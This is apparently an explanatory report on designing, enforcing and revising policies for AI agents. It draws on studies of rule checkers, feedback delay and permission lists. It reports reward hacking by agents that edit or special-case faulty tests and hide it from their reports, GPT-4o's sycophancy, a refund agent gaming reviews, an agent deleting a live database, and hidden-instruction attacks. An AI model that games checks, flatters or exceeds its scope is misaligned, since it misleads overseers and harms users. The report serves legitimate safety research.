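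Even a fairly accurate check can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, and a check catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 refunds, it flags 18 wrong ones and 49 correct ones.

A check that runs before a payment can prevent a loss, while a complaint a week later can only help improve the next version of the policy (discussed later under feedback). Checking beforehand matters most where the harm is hard to undo, as with an overdose.

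### Following the rule and getting a good result

Each domain has some things that are easy to check and others that are not.

| Domain | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The dose is within the limit for the patient's weight | The advice was sound |
| Law | The cited case exists | The argument is a good one |
| Finance | The ledger matches the bank's records | The investment suits the client |
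| Agent tasks | The database shows the right refund | The conversation helped the customer |

The easier checks mostly show whether someone followed a rule, and a result can pass them and still be bad, as when a dose is within the limit but treats the wrong illness. In the earlier accounting of harm, checking whether the agent followed the rules measures the compliance rate, and checking results measures rule correctness. An operator who does both can tell what to fix. If the agent followed the rule and the result was bad, the rule probably needs to change. If the agent broke the rule and the result was bad, adding instructions on the same subject may not help. If breaking the rule often leads to good results, the rule is probably over-inclusive.

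Checks also make detail worthwhile when they enforce rules outside the text, using code or a separate checker to block forbidden actions. In the refund example, the agent complied with the longer policy 90% of the time. If code raised that to 100% and the rules were right 97% of the time, harm would fall from 24.2 to 21.4 cases per 1,000. If the rules were right only 70% of the time, harm would rise slightly, from 51.4 to 51.6, because the code would enforce the bad rules too.

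### Putting rules into code

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote the τ²-bench airline and retail policies in Datalog, a language for logical rules. Their system records messages, tool calls and results, and tracks which of these may have influenced others. Before the agent acts, a separate program checks the action and this record against the rules. One airline rule, for example, blocks a booking that includes bags if the customer never asked for any. When the program blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try again.

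Three models attempted every airline and retail task four times with the program and four times without it. Their prompts included the written policy in every attempt. The next table shows pass^4.

| Model | Airline, without → with | Retail, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% → 72.0% | 77.2% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% → 62.0% | 64.0% → 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76.0% → 68.0% | 74.6% → 77.2% |

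The gains came from tasks in which the program blocked something. It did so in 33 of the 150 model-task pairs in the airline domain, and pass^4 rose by 45.5 points in those 33. Palumbo and colleagues attribute the small differences elsewhere to chance. Gemini's decline in the airline domain amounts to four tasks.

They also tested a system that looks for links between drugs and medical problems. Its agents were required to get a supervisor's approval before consulting official drug labels. The agents consulted the labels without approval 40 times in 15 runs when this rule wasn't enforced, and never when it was. Their conclusions were correct in every run, with or without enforcement.

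Enforcement can make an agent less useful in other settings. In a test where attackers hid instructions in the material an agent read, Datalog rules lowered the attacks' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

The program guarantees only that the agent obeys the Datalog rules. If a rule leaves out a condition, the program will allow actions that the policy's writer meant to forbid. A language model can translate a policy into Datalog, but it may drop a clause or invent one, so Palumbo and colleagues check that the rules cover every requirement in the policy and add none of their own.

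*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) applied the same idea to instruction files for coding agents. It turns each rule into a check, such as a filter that intercepts a forbidden command or a search for a forbidden pattern in the code. Sharma had a language model write instruction files for 12 software projects from their existing documentation, and ContextCov produced 788 checks from those files. GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 tasks in three ways.

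| What the agent received | Final code that broke no rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instruction file and comments from a language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Instruction file and results of the compiled checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance comparison favours ContextCov because the checks that graded the final code had also told the agent what to fix. The checks also make mistakes. Human reviewers confirmed about 83% of 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code.

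The number of problems solved comes from separate tests, so it is better evidence that the checks did no damage. It also shows that solutions that follow the rules often fail. With ContextCov, the agent produced 265 solutions that broke no rule, but 109 of them did not solve the problem.

### Checkers that read the conversation

Some rules are hard to put into code because they depend on what people said. An airline agent must get the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking, and customers can confirm in many ways. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two-thirds of the airline requirements in τ²-bench are procedural rules of this kind. It notes that an airline policy published by Palumbo's team checks such conditions by searching for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase.

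In PolicyGuard, a language model checks each action that would change the database before it runs. The checker reads the whole conversation and the policy, then either allows the action or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. In the main version, it also has a checklist for each tool, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the policy. The agent and its checker were the same model. The next table compares pass^4 in the airline domain with results for ToolGuard, an earlier system whose code checks the details of a tool call but not the conversation.

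| Agent | No checker | Code checks | Model checker, policy only | Model checker, policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

The code checks lowered two of the three scores because they blocked too many legitimate changes. With the checklist, all three agents avoided every forbidden change on all four attempts, and none completed fewer permitted ones. When the researchers hid the conversation from GPT-5.4's checker, the agent failed all 104 attempts at permitted changes.

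Comparing the last two columns also gives a small test of whether added detail helps. Giving the checker a checklist raised pass^4 by 4 to 10 points more than giving it the policy alone. Statistical tests support the overall gain from PolicyGuard across the three models, but not the extra gain from the checklist.

A checker that runs only when the agent attempts a risky action can't correct mistakes made earlier in the conversation. PolicyGuide, the later system by Kang and colleagues, therefore checks the agent's progress each time the customer replies. It uses the graph of required steps described earlier to track each request and give the agent its next step. With GPT-5.4, it raised average pass^4 across the three domains from 42% to 62%. In telecom, where the order of steps matters most, the score rose from 19% to 61%.

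PolicyGuide is less strict than a program that blocks every forbidden action. It stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message and sends the agent advice, but an agent that ignored it and immediately tried again could make the change.

### Whether the text or the enforcement does the work

A sceptic could argue that this evidence shows the value of enforcement, not of detailed instructions. The agents in the Datalog experiment had the same written policy with and without the program, and only the program changed the result. An operator could conclude that it should write code instead of policy.

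But code can only enforce a precise rule. A program can't block "unreasonable" refunds until someone specifies which refunds those are, such as any above $500 without a manager's approval. ContextCov can block a forbidden command outright, but it passes broad design principles to a language model, which only issues warnings. When a rule is ambiguous, ContextCov applies the strictest reading. If the rule is to use one tool for installing packages, it blocks the alternatives everywhere, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. Stating the intended scope in the rule would prevent that.

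The PolicyGuide experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the checker from the effect of more detailed instructions, because it varied both. These are its pass^4 scores with GPT-5.4 on a 40-task subset in retail and telecom.

| Domain | No checker, policy only | No checker, graph in the agent's prompt | Checker with the policy only | Checker with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
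| Retail | 57.5% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 67.5% |

Giving the agent the graph helped little or made it worse, and a checker that had only the policy helped modestly or not at all. Combining the graph with a checker worked much better than either alone. The detail that led the agent to complete fewer permitted changes in retail became useful when a separate checker applied it one step at a time. This result comes from one model on a fairly small set of tasks, but it suggests that procedural detail is worth writing, even if the sceptic is right to keep it out of the agent's instructions.

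None of these experiments removed the enforced rules from the agent's prompt, so it is unclear how much of the policy the agent still needs. It probably needs some, because an agent that wasn't told about the $500 limit could promise a customer $600 before the code stopped the payment.

### When the check becomes the target

A check can also mislead an operator if the agent learns to pass it without doing the work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it means the agent itself is working against the instructions. The agent in the first section that approved refunds to get good reviews had found a similar shortcut.

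Programming is good for studying this because agents can usually see the tests that judge their work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a test might accept only 3 when the correct answer was 2. A solution that follows the specification can't pass, so any pass means the agent took a shortcut. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

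The researchers compared four prompts, all of which told the model in capital letters not to modify the tests. The loosest told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it that if a test was flawed, it should stop and explain the flaw rather than shape the code to pass. On one set of short tasks, GPT-5 exploited the tests 92% of the time with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%.

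Wording mattered much less on tasks from real software projects, where GPT-5 exploited the tests 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.1's rates were 55% and 50%. Letting the models end the task by asking for a person helped more. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated exploitation, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not the other shortcuts.

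Those models date from 2025. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 20 small tasks that each had one faulty test. They told agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never exploited the faulty test in 240 attempts. The other models did so in 65% to 100% of theirs.

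Most of these agents obeyed the literal wording of the ban. Of the 467 attempts in which an agent exploited a test, only 27 involved editing the test file. In the rest, the agent changed its own code to give the wrong answer needed to pass the test, and the ban didn't mention doing that. Agents sometimes break even a direct ban. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged a restriction on changing tests but added a file to the test folder anyway.

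Ozer and Nti also added an instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that the agent should leave the test failing and report the conflict. Exploitation fell sharply, with none of the seven models exploiting a test in 280 attempts. The researchers added this condition after the planned study, so the result needs confirming in a separate study, but it is consistent with ImpossibleBench, where giving models an alternative to exploiting tests also helped. The instruction told agents which of two conflicting goals to give up and made an honest failure acceptable.

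That instruction works for a conflict someone has foreseen. To cover shortcuts nobody has thought of, an operator could ban the purpose as well as the method. The policy file in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) prohibits any approach that gets a passing score without a correct, general solution, and lists examples such as editing tests or faking results. Anti-avoidance rules in tax law similarly add a general standard to specific prohibitions.

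### Whether bans work better when breaches are visible

An agent might take a ban more seriously if it expects someone to notice a breach. To test this, researchers would need four groups of agents, one for each combination of ban or no ban and notice or no notice that someone will check. No study here has all four groups, but two come close.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested several sentences, each added separately to Claude Sonnet 5.5's prompt, on 60 impossible tasks. Without an added sentence, the model exploited the faulty test in 22 tasks. It did so in 8 when the prompt said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, in 6 when it said that a person would review the work, and in 6 when it said only that the session was recorded. A plain instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced the number to 1. Performance on a separate set of possible tasks hardly changed. Ghosh never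 combined the instruction against special cases with a notice of review or recording, but with only one breach left, doing so would have shown little further benefit for this model on these tasks. Ghosh works for Cygnux Labs and created the recording tool used in the study.

Sonnet 5.5 never exploited a test in the study by Ozer and Nti. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so a rate from either one is a poor guide to how the same model will behave with others.

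Ozer and Nti banned every agent from editing tests and told half of them that a human auditor would review every file change. The notice lowered exploitation in the five planned models, but not by enough to rule out chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%, and Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, went from 57 of 60 attempts to 26. Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini changed little or not at all. Since most agents took a shortcut that the ban didn't cover, the study shows more about the effect of being watched than about whether watching strengthens a ban.

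The evidence therefore favours naming the forbidden shortcut over announcing a review, at least for Sonnet 5.5. It doesn't settle whether the two work better together. Checking is still worthwhile even if it doesn't change how the agent behaves, because it shows the operator which rules need fixing. In Ghosh's study, a language model that read the full record caught all 55 of the exploits it examined and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest attempts. Fixed rules in code caught 27 of the 55.

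Asking the agent for a final report on what it had changed and why also worked. When Ghosh did this, the agent disclosed the special case all 55 times. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it 0 out of 52 times. The models in the study by Ozer and Nti disclosed less, and Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict in its reports on 120 exploits. A final report is easy to request, but an operator shouldn't use it as the only check.

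## How quickly and how clearly errors are reported back

A check helps improve the instructions only if the person who edits them learns the result. *Feedback latency* is the time between an action and a reliable report of whether it was harmful. *Feedback noise* is how often reports are wrong or don't identify the cause.

Operators usually revise instructions in a loop. The agent acts, and the operator learns of a harm, looks for its cause, edits the instructions and tests the edit. Delay and noise affect every step after the agent acts.

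| Step | Effect of delay | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the harm | The agent repeats the error in the meantime | Some harms go unreported, and some reports are false |
| Find the cause | The policy or the model may have changed since | The report doesn't show which rule was responsible |
| Edit the text | Old complaints keep arriving and invite further edits | The operator writes a rule against the wrong cause |
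| Test the edit | The results take as long to arrive as the first report | The test needs more cases |

If an error in the refund policy causes five bad refunds a day and the shop doesn't learn of it for 60 days, it makes 300 bad refunds before it can respond. If it then tests the corrected policy on real requests, it waits another 60 days for the outcomes. Together, these delays take up the full four months available to repair a rule in the earlier example of drift.

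### How many cases it takes to notice a failure

Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs a developer has to inspect to discover a missing requirement. Any one example reveals the problem with probability p_relevant · p_violated · p_noticed, the product of the three chances described in the first section. The chance that N independent examples all fail to reveal it is 1 minus this product, raised to the power N. If the developer wants to discover the problem with probability p_s, then

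N = ln(1 − p_s) / ln(1 − p_relevant · p_violated · p_noticed)

In the earlier example, where the three chances were 20%, 50% and 100%, the formula gives 29 examples for a 95% chance of discovery.

For a rarer failure, suppose the requirement is relevant to 0.1% of cases, the model violates it in 10% of those cases, and the developer notices half the violations. Each example then has a 0.005% chance of revealing the problem, so the developer needs about 60,000 examples for a 95% chance of discovering it. A shop with 1,000 requests a day receives that many in two months, but a manager who reads 50 conversations a day would need more than three years to read them.

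The operator can reduce the number of examples from about 60,000 to 59 by writing artificial requests to which the requirement is always relevant, which raises p_relevant to 1. Yang and colleagues suggest generating such examples to reveal rare cases. But someone has to think of the type of case first, so this helps least in domains where situations are hard to list in advance.

The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. Fifty conversations about the same faulty kettle reveal less than fifty about different products.

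### How many cases it takes to test an edit

After editing the policy, the operator needs to know whether the new version causes less harm. A common standard for such tests is a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (80% power). To compare harm rates p₁ and p₂, each version then needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

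cases. Telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 cases per version. A shop that divides 1,000 daily requests equally between the two versions would have enough after nine or ten days, plus the time it takes to learn the outcomes. The accurate version of the refund policy in the first section lowered harm from 2.96% to 2.42%. Detecting that improvement would take about 14,000 requests per version, or four weeks.

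Mislabelled outcomes raise these numbers sharply. The next table repeats the comparison of 1% with 0.5% using less reliable checks.

| How the operator learns of harm | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| A perfect check | 4,700 |
| Misses half of the harms, raises no false alarms | 9,400 |
| Misses 10% of harms, flags 1% of harmless cases | 13,000 |
| Misses 10% of harms, flags 5% of harmless cases | 46,000 |

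False alarms do the most damage here because harmless cases are much more common than harmful ones. With the last check, a test that should take ten days takes three months.

A faster option is to run both versions on stored requests whose right answers the operator already knows. The operator doesn't have to wait for outcomes, and usually needs fewer requests because both versions are tested on the same ones. But stored requests can't show how customers would react to the new version's replies, so the operator still has to monitor it in use.

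### Rules against the wrong cause

If 1% of cases are harmful, the last check in the table flags about 59 cases in 1,000, and only nine of those are harmful. An operator who banned whatever the flagged cases had in common would mostly restrict harmless behaviour.

Even a correct report of harm can mislead if it doesn't show the cause. Suppose a fault in the payment system makes a shop pay some refunds twice, and most of the affected customers had written to it more than once. The operator tells the agent to refuse repeated requests. Double payments may fall a little, which makes the rule look successful. But the fault remains, and the agent now turns away customers who have a valid second claim.

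Ordinary variation can also make a useless rule look effective. A shop with 7,000 requests a week and a steady 1% rate of harm has about 70 harmful outcomes in an average week, but 80 or more in roughly one week in eight. If the operator adds a rule after each bad week, the following week will usually be better even if the rule does nothing.

### Delay and overcorrection

Delayed error reports can also lead an operator to overcorrect. If the shop repairs a bad rule today but complaints arrive 60 days after a refund, complaints about the old rule will continue for two months. An operator who takes them as proof that the repair failed might add a stricter rule every week, and the policy would have eight unnecessary rules by the time the complaints stop.

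People make similar mistakes in simulated businesses. In Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), people managed an inventory and did worse when their decisions took longer to have an effect and had stronger side effects. In related experiments, people often failed to allow for earlier actions that had not yet taken effect.

Practice doesn't reliably overcome the difficulty of learning from complex feedback. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) had people repeatedly play a simulation of a new product's market. Their average results improved, but complex feedback still hurt their results as much as before.

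The evidence about delay itself is more mixed. An earlier experiment, *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), found that people did worse when their actions had stronger side effects, but could not show that the length of the delay mattered. These studies also tested people controlling a quantity, not editing a policy. They still give an operator reason to record when the decision behind each complaint was made, so that the operator can separate decisions made before an edit from those made after it.

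### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished *kind* learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from *wicked* ones, where it is absent or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives his example of a meteorologist, who works in a kind environment because she knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current information, and finds out the next day whether it rained.

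Hogarth and two colleagues later defined an environment as kind when the setting in which people learn closely matches the one in which they apply what they have learned, and wicked when it doesn't (summary quoted in Brooker, 2019, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*). A refund policy that an operator has refined on requests from long-standing customers may therefore fail with new customers, even if every outcome the operator saw was correctly labelled.

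A refund desk can be wicked in another way, because the shop hears more from honest customers it wrongly refuses than from dishonest customers it wrongly pays. If the agent makes ten mistakes of each kind a day, and the shop learns of half the wrongful refusals but only 2% of the wrongful payments, it will hear of 25 wrongful refusals for every wrongful payment. It will then probably loosen its policy, even though the policy was equally wrong in both directions.

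In the worst case, acting on a belief produces the evidence for it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) repeats Hogarth's example of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed his suspicions by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them.

Kahneman had long documented errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did because the infections had early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. A stock trader is less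 likely to develop this kind of skill because a stock's price should already reflect any useful public information. An expert's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether the two conditions hold.

An operator who writes rules from experience depends on the same conditions, but a written rule can succeed where individual experience fails, as long as someone collects the outcomes. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1954 review by Paul Meehl of about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the psychologists had.

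Consistency explains some of that advantage. In a later study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a formula that imitated how each clinician weighed the scores. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights every time. So noisy outcomes are a reason to avoid rules based on a few memorable cases, but not always a reason to avoid detailed rules.

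### Learning safety rules from one-bit warnings

AI models can now carry out parts of the revision loop themselves. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether a model could write its own safety rules when the only safety feedback at each step was one bit of information, either a warning that the action had been dangerous or no warning.

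The main tests were five simple grid games. In one, a box blocks the direct route to the goal, and taking that route means pushing the box into a corner, which can't be undone. The direct route earns 45 points on the score the model can see, but only 35 on a hidden score that includes the damage. A slightly longer route earns 43 on both. After every three attempts, the model reviewed its moves and any warnings, then rewrote its list of rules.

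After three rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 triggered a median of zero warnings in all five games. In the box game, it worked out that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous but entering from the west was safe. Telling the model only whether an attempt had included any danger also worked, though it sometimes took another round.

When Gallego withheld the warnings, revision could make the model less safe. In a boat-racing game, Sonnet 4.6 travelled in the safe direction with its original instructions and had a median hidden score of 20. The revision loop worked quickly, but its feedback measured the visible score rather than the hidden one. After the model revised its instructions to raise the visible score, its median hidden score fell to −10.

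Gallego also added false warnings in up to half of the safe steps and told the model that warnings might be unreliable. At the highest rate, the average hidden score fell by 15%. It did not fall in two games, but fell by 59% in one where the model had to avoid a tempting shortcut even when no supervisor was present.

The model partly filtered out false warnings by looking for repeated ones. One of its rules was to treat an action as dangerous only after warnings in at least two episodes. If a safe action occurs once in each of three episodes, this rule mislabels it as dangerous about 3% of the time when 10% of safe steps trigger a false warning, but 50% of the time when 50% do.

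Gallego used small games with immediate warnings, ran each condition only a few times, and did not test missed dangers or delayed warnings. Gallego expects missed dangers to be worse than false alarms, since repetition can expose a false alarm but a danger that never triggers a warning leaves nothing to examine.

### Why an explanation helps

When a warning points to one step in a small game, the error has few possible causes, but when an airline agent handles a request wrongly, the fault could lie in any clause of its policy. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback an agent needs in that situation, using τ-bench tasks in which following the written policy produced a result the benchmark counted as wrong.

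After each task, a second model reviewed the conversation and the feedback and could add or revise an entry in the agent's notes on the policy. The agent then attempted three new tasks involving the same gap. The next table shows how often Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on these new airline tasks.

| Feedback | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
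| Pass or fail, with an explanation of the right action | 74% | 48% |
| Clarification of the policy written by a person | 90% | 87% |

Pass-or-fail feedback helped on some attempts but never reliably. It also made the agent slightly less consistent on the original tasks, where its rate of success on all four attempts fell from 58% to 52%. With explanations, the rate was 59%.

Even a good explanation can lead to a rule that is too broad. The airline's policy gave insured customers a refund if they cancelled for health or weather reasons, but the answer key also allowed other reasons. After feedback on one case, the reviewing model widened the rule, and the agent then allowed a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. The model limited the rule to unforeseen circumstances after feedback on this second error, so an operator who had stopped after the first edit would have been left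 with a rule that was too broad.

Choi and colleagues built the experiment's tasks from discrepancies between τ-bench's answer key and its written policy, and treated the key as correct. Others had treated such discrepancies as mistakes in the key. If they were mistakes, the agent learned them as readily as it would have learned real requirements. The researchers trusted the person giving feedback throughout, and left noisy feedback for later work.

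Specific grading also helps programs that rewrite prompts automatically. Yang and colleagues gave one such program a single score from 1 to 10 for each output. Its prompts raised compliance by 5.0 and 3.3 percentage points on two tasks but lowered it by 1.8 points on the third. The version described earlier, which received a separate score for each requirement, raised compliance on all three tasks, by 8.8, 7.8 and 0.8 points. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, since Yang and colleagues measured compliance with those same requirements.

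A program that tries many prompts can also pick one that scored well by luck, even if every grade is correct. Suppose it tests nine versions of a refund policy on 30 requests each, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. The highest of the nine scores will be about 90% on average. The operator can correct for this by testing the top-scoring version on new requests.

### Fast feedback that misled OpenAI

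In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how several kinds of feedback failed to prevent this.

ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as they read it. OpenAI added these ratings to the reward signals it used to train the model. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

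The tests before release had similar gaps. The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

More ratings would not have fixed this, because a larger sample reduces random noise but not bias. If users approve of 90% of flattering answers and 80% of honest but unwelcome ones, a million ratings will only make a company more certain that flattery is better.

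More detailed instructions might not have helped either. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy, but the training rewarded the model for something other than following that rule.

OpenAI corrected the error quickly once it noticed it. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The edit helped in the meantime, but withdrawing the model removed the cause. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user tests look good.

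### Delays in medicine, litigation, investment and software

The times in the next table are rough orders of magnitude. They vary as much within each domain as between domains.

| Domain | Quick, clear news | Slow or unclear news | What hides the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | An allergic reaction, within minutes or hours | A missed cancer, after months or years | Patients may recover or get worse whatever the treatment |
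| Litigation | A court rejects a late filing, within days or weeks | A contract clause fails in a dispute years later | Most cases settle, so no judge rules on the argument |
| Investment | A payment goes to the wrong account, within days | A strategy turns out to have no real advantage, after decades | Luck outweighs skill over short periods |
| Software | A test fails, within seconds or minutes | An attacker finds a security hole years later | Several changes may have gone live together |

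Kahneman and Klein found the same unevenness in human expertise. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found skill among accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists. Doctors, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at recognising fraud.

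In investing, news arrives often but feedback can still be slow. Prices change every second, but suppose a strategy beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points in the yearly difference. An investor would need about 49 years of results to confirm the advantage at the same 5% significance and 80% power. Investors may therefore never be able to fairly test a rule about which shares to buy, whereas a rule about which account to debit can improve within a week.

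Litigation has few cases as well as long delays. A law firm that handles 200 lawsuits a year would need 47 years to collect the 9,400 cases required to tell a 1% rate of serious error from a 0.5% rate. The firm could instead have senior lawyers review the agent's work within days and explain what they would change, as in the PolicyBank experiment. Hospitals can similarly use an early measurement, such as blood pressure, rather than waiting years to see who has a stroke.

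These substitutes make revision possible in slow domains, but they can mislead, as thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI. In the late 1980s, researchers gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer deaths. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died more often than those who took a placebo. A policy that told an agent to recommend the drugs whenever a heart monitor showed irregular beats would have passed every early check.

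## Permitted and forbidden actions in open-ended agent tasks

An operator can learn from errors only if it can tolerate their consequences. In 2026, a coding agent working on a company's staging environment, a copy of its system used for testing, reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user intended the agent to work only in staging, but the instruction did not enforce that limit. The loss disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

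A refund agent can use only the tools the shop gives it. An agent that works on files, servers and the web can often write and run its own commands, so nobody can list every harmful thing it might do. But the operator can often list what the agent should work on, such as one folder, two servers or three websites.

### Two kinds of list

A *prohibition list* names what the agent may not do and allows everything else. A *permission list* names what the agent may do, and everything else is blocked or needs a person's approval.

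In the earlier accounting of harm, gaps in a prohibition list lower coverage, because the agent uses its default judgment for any action the list leaves out. A permission list covers every action, because it forbids any it doesn't list. But each legitimate action the writer forgot is then wrongly forbidden, which lowers rule correctness.

| | Prohibition list | Permission list |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted action | The agent may take it | The agent must stop or ask |
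| How it fails | The writer missed a harmful action | The writer missed a necessary action, or the agent does harm within a permitted target |
| When the operator learns of a gap | Often after the damage | Usually at once, because the work stops |
| Cost in usefulness | Broad bans also block legitimate work | Blocked tasks and frequent requests for approval |

The third row is a reason to prefer permission lists in domains with slow feedback. Someone complains the same day if a permission list omits an action the agent needs, but a harmful action missing from a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed until an agent takes it.

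Lists of forbidden commands usually have gaps. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 lists that developers had written for agents and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block the operations they targeted. The lists averaged about eight rules each, and completing one would take about 217 more. Software enforces these lists, so the failures come from missing rules rather than from agents disobeying them.

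### What the lists cost

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested both approaches on 600 artificial office tasks for a fictional company. Each task required some of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and calculated how much of the total risk each approach removed, compared with granting every permission for every task.

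In Noyan's tests, risk fell by 27.9% when each department had only the permissions its staff might need. Adding a small language model that predicted what each task required increased the reduction to 84.4%, but the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 11, but it granted unnecessary permissions more often. No setting of either model met the standard Noyan had set in advance, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a necessary permission and that precision reach a minimum level.

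Noyan's prohibitions, which banned certain combinations of permissions, added no measurable protection when the small model was in use. Without the model, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the remaining risk in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In this test, permissions fitted to each task removed far more risk than prohibitions, while blocking a broadly similar share of work. Real tasks might be harder to classify, and an attacker who can influence a task's description could cause the model to grant too many permissions.

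An operator can have a person review whatever the list blocks, but this may be a weak safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but people who approve nearly everything can easily miss a harmful one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues for judging permission schemes by wrongful denials and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

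It also distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission to use it on a particular object, recipient or amount. Permission to send email is much broader than permission to email one customer about one order. Someone has to specify the target to grant the narrower permission.

### Why naming the target matters most

Ji and colleagues tested what agents do when an instruction is harmless but incomplete. They wrote 69 tasks in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, and based each on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. The tasks included deleting old branches of code, restarting a service and silencing an alert. The researchers varied the wording of each instruction in three ways:

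- *Clarity of intent* had four levels, from a fully specified action to a vague request with hints that the system was live.
- *Certainty of target* had four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which could refer to several objects.
- *Possible damage* had two levels. The action affected either a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would spread and be impossible to undo.

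This gave 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. Each task's environment, tools and correct action stayed the same across its 32 versions, so any consistent difference in behaviour should come from the wording.

The researchers tested five combinations of a model and a *harness*, the program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. The agents could act without asking for confirmation. After each run, a program checked what had changed. A run counted as a safe success if the agent had taken the intended action and done nothing more. If an agent acted but the run was not a safe success, the agent had changed the wrong target, exceeded the scope of the task (for example, by using a broader command than it needed), or both.

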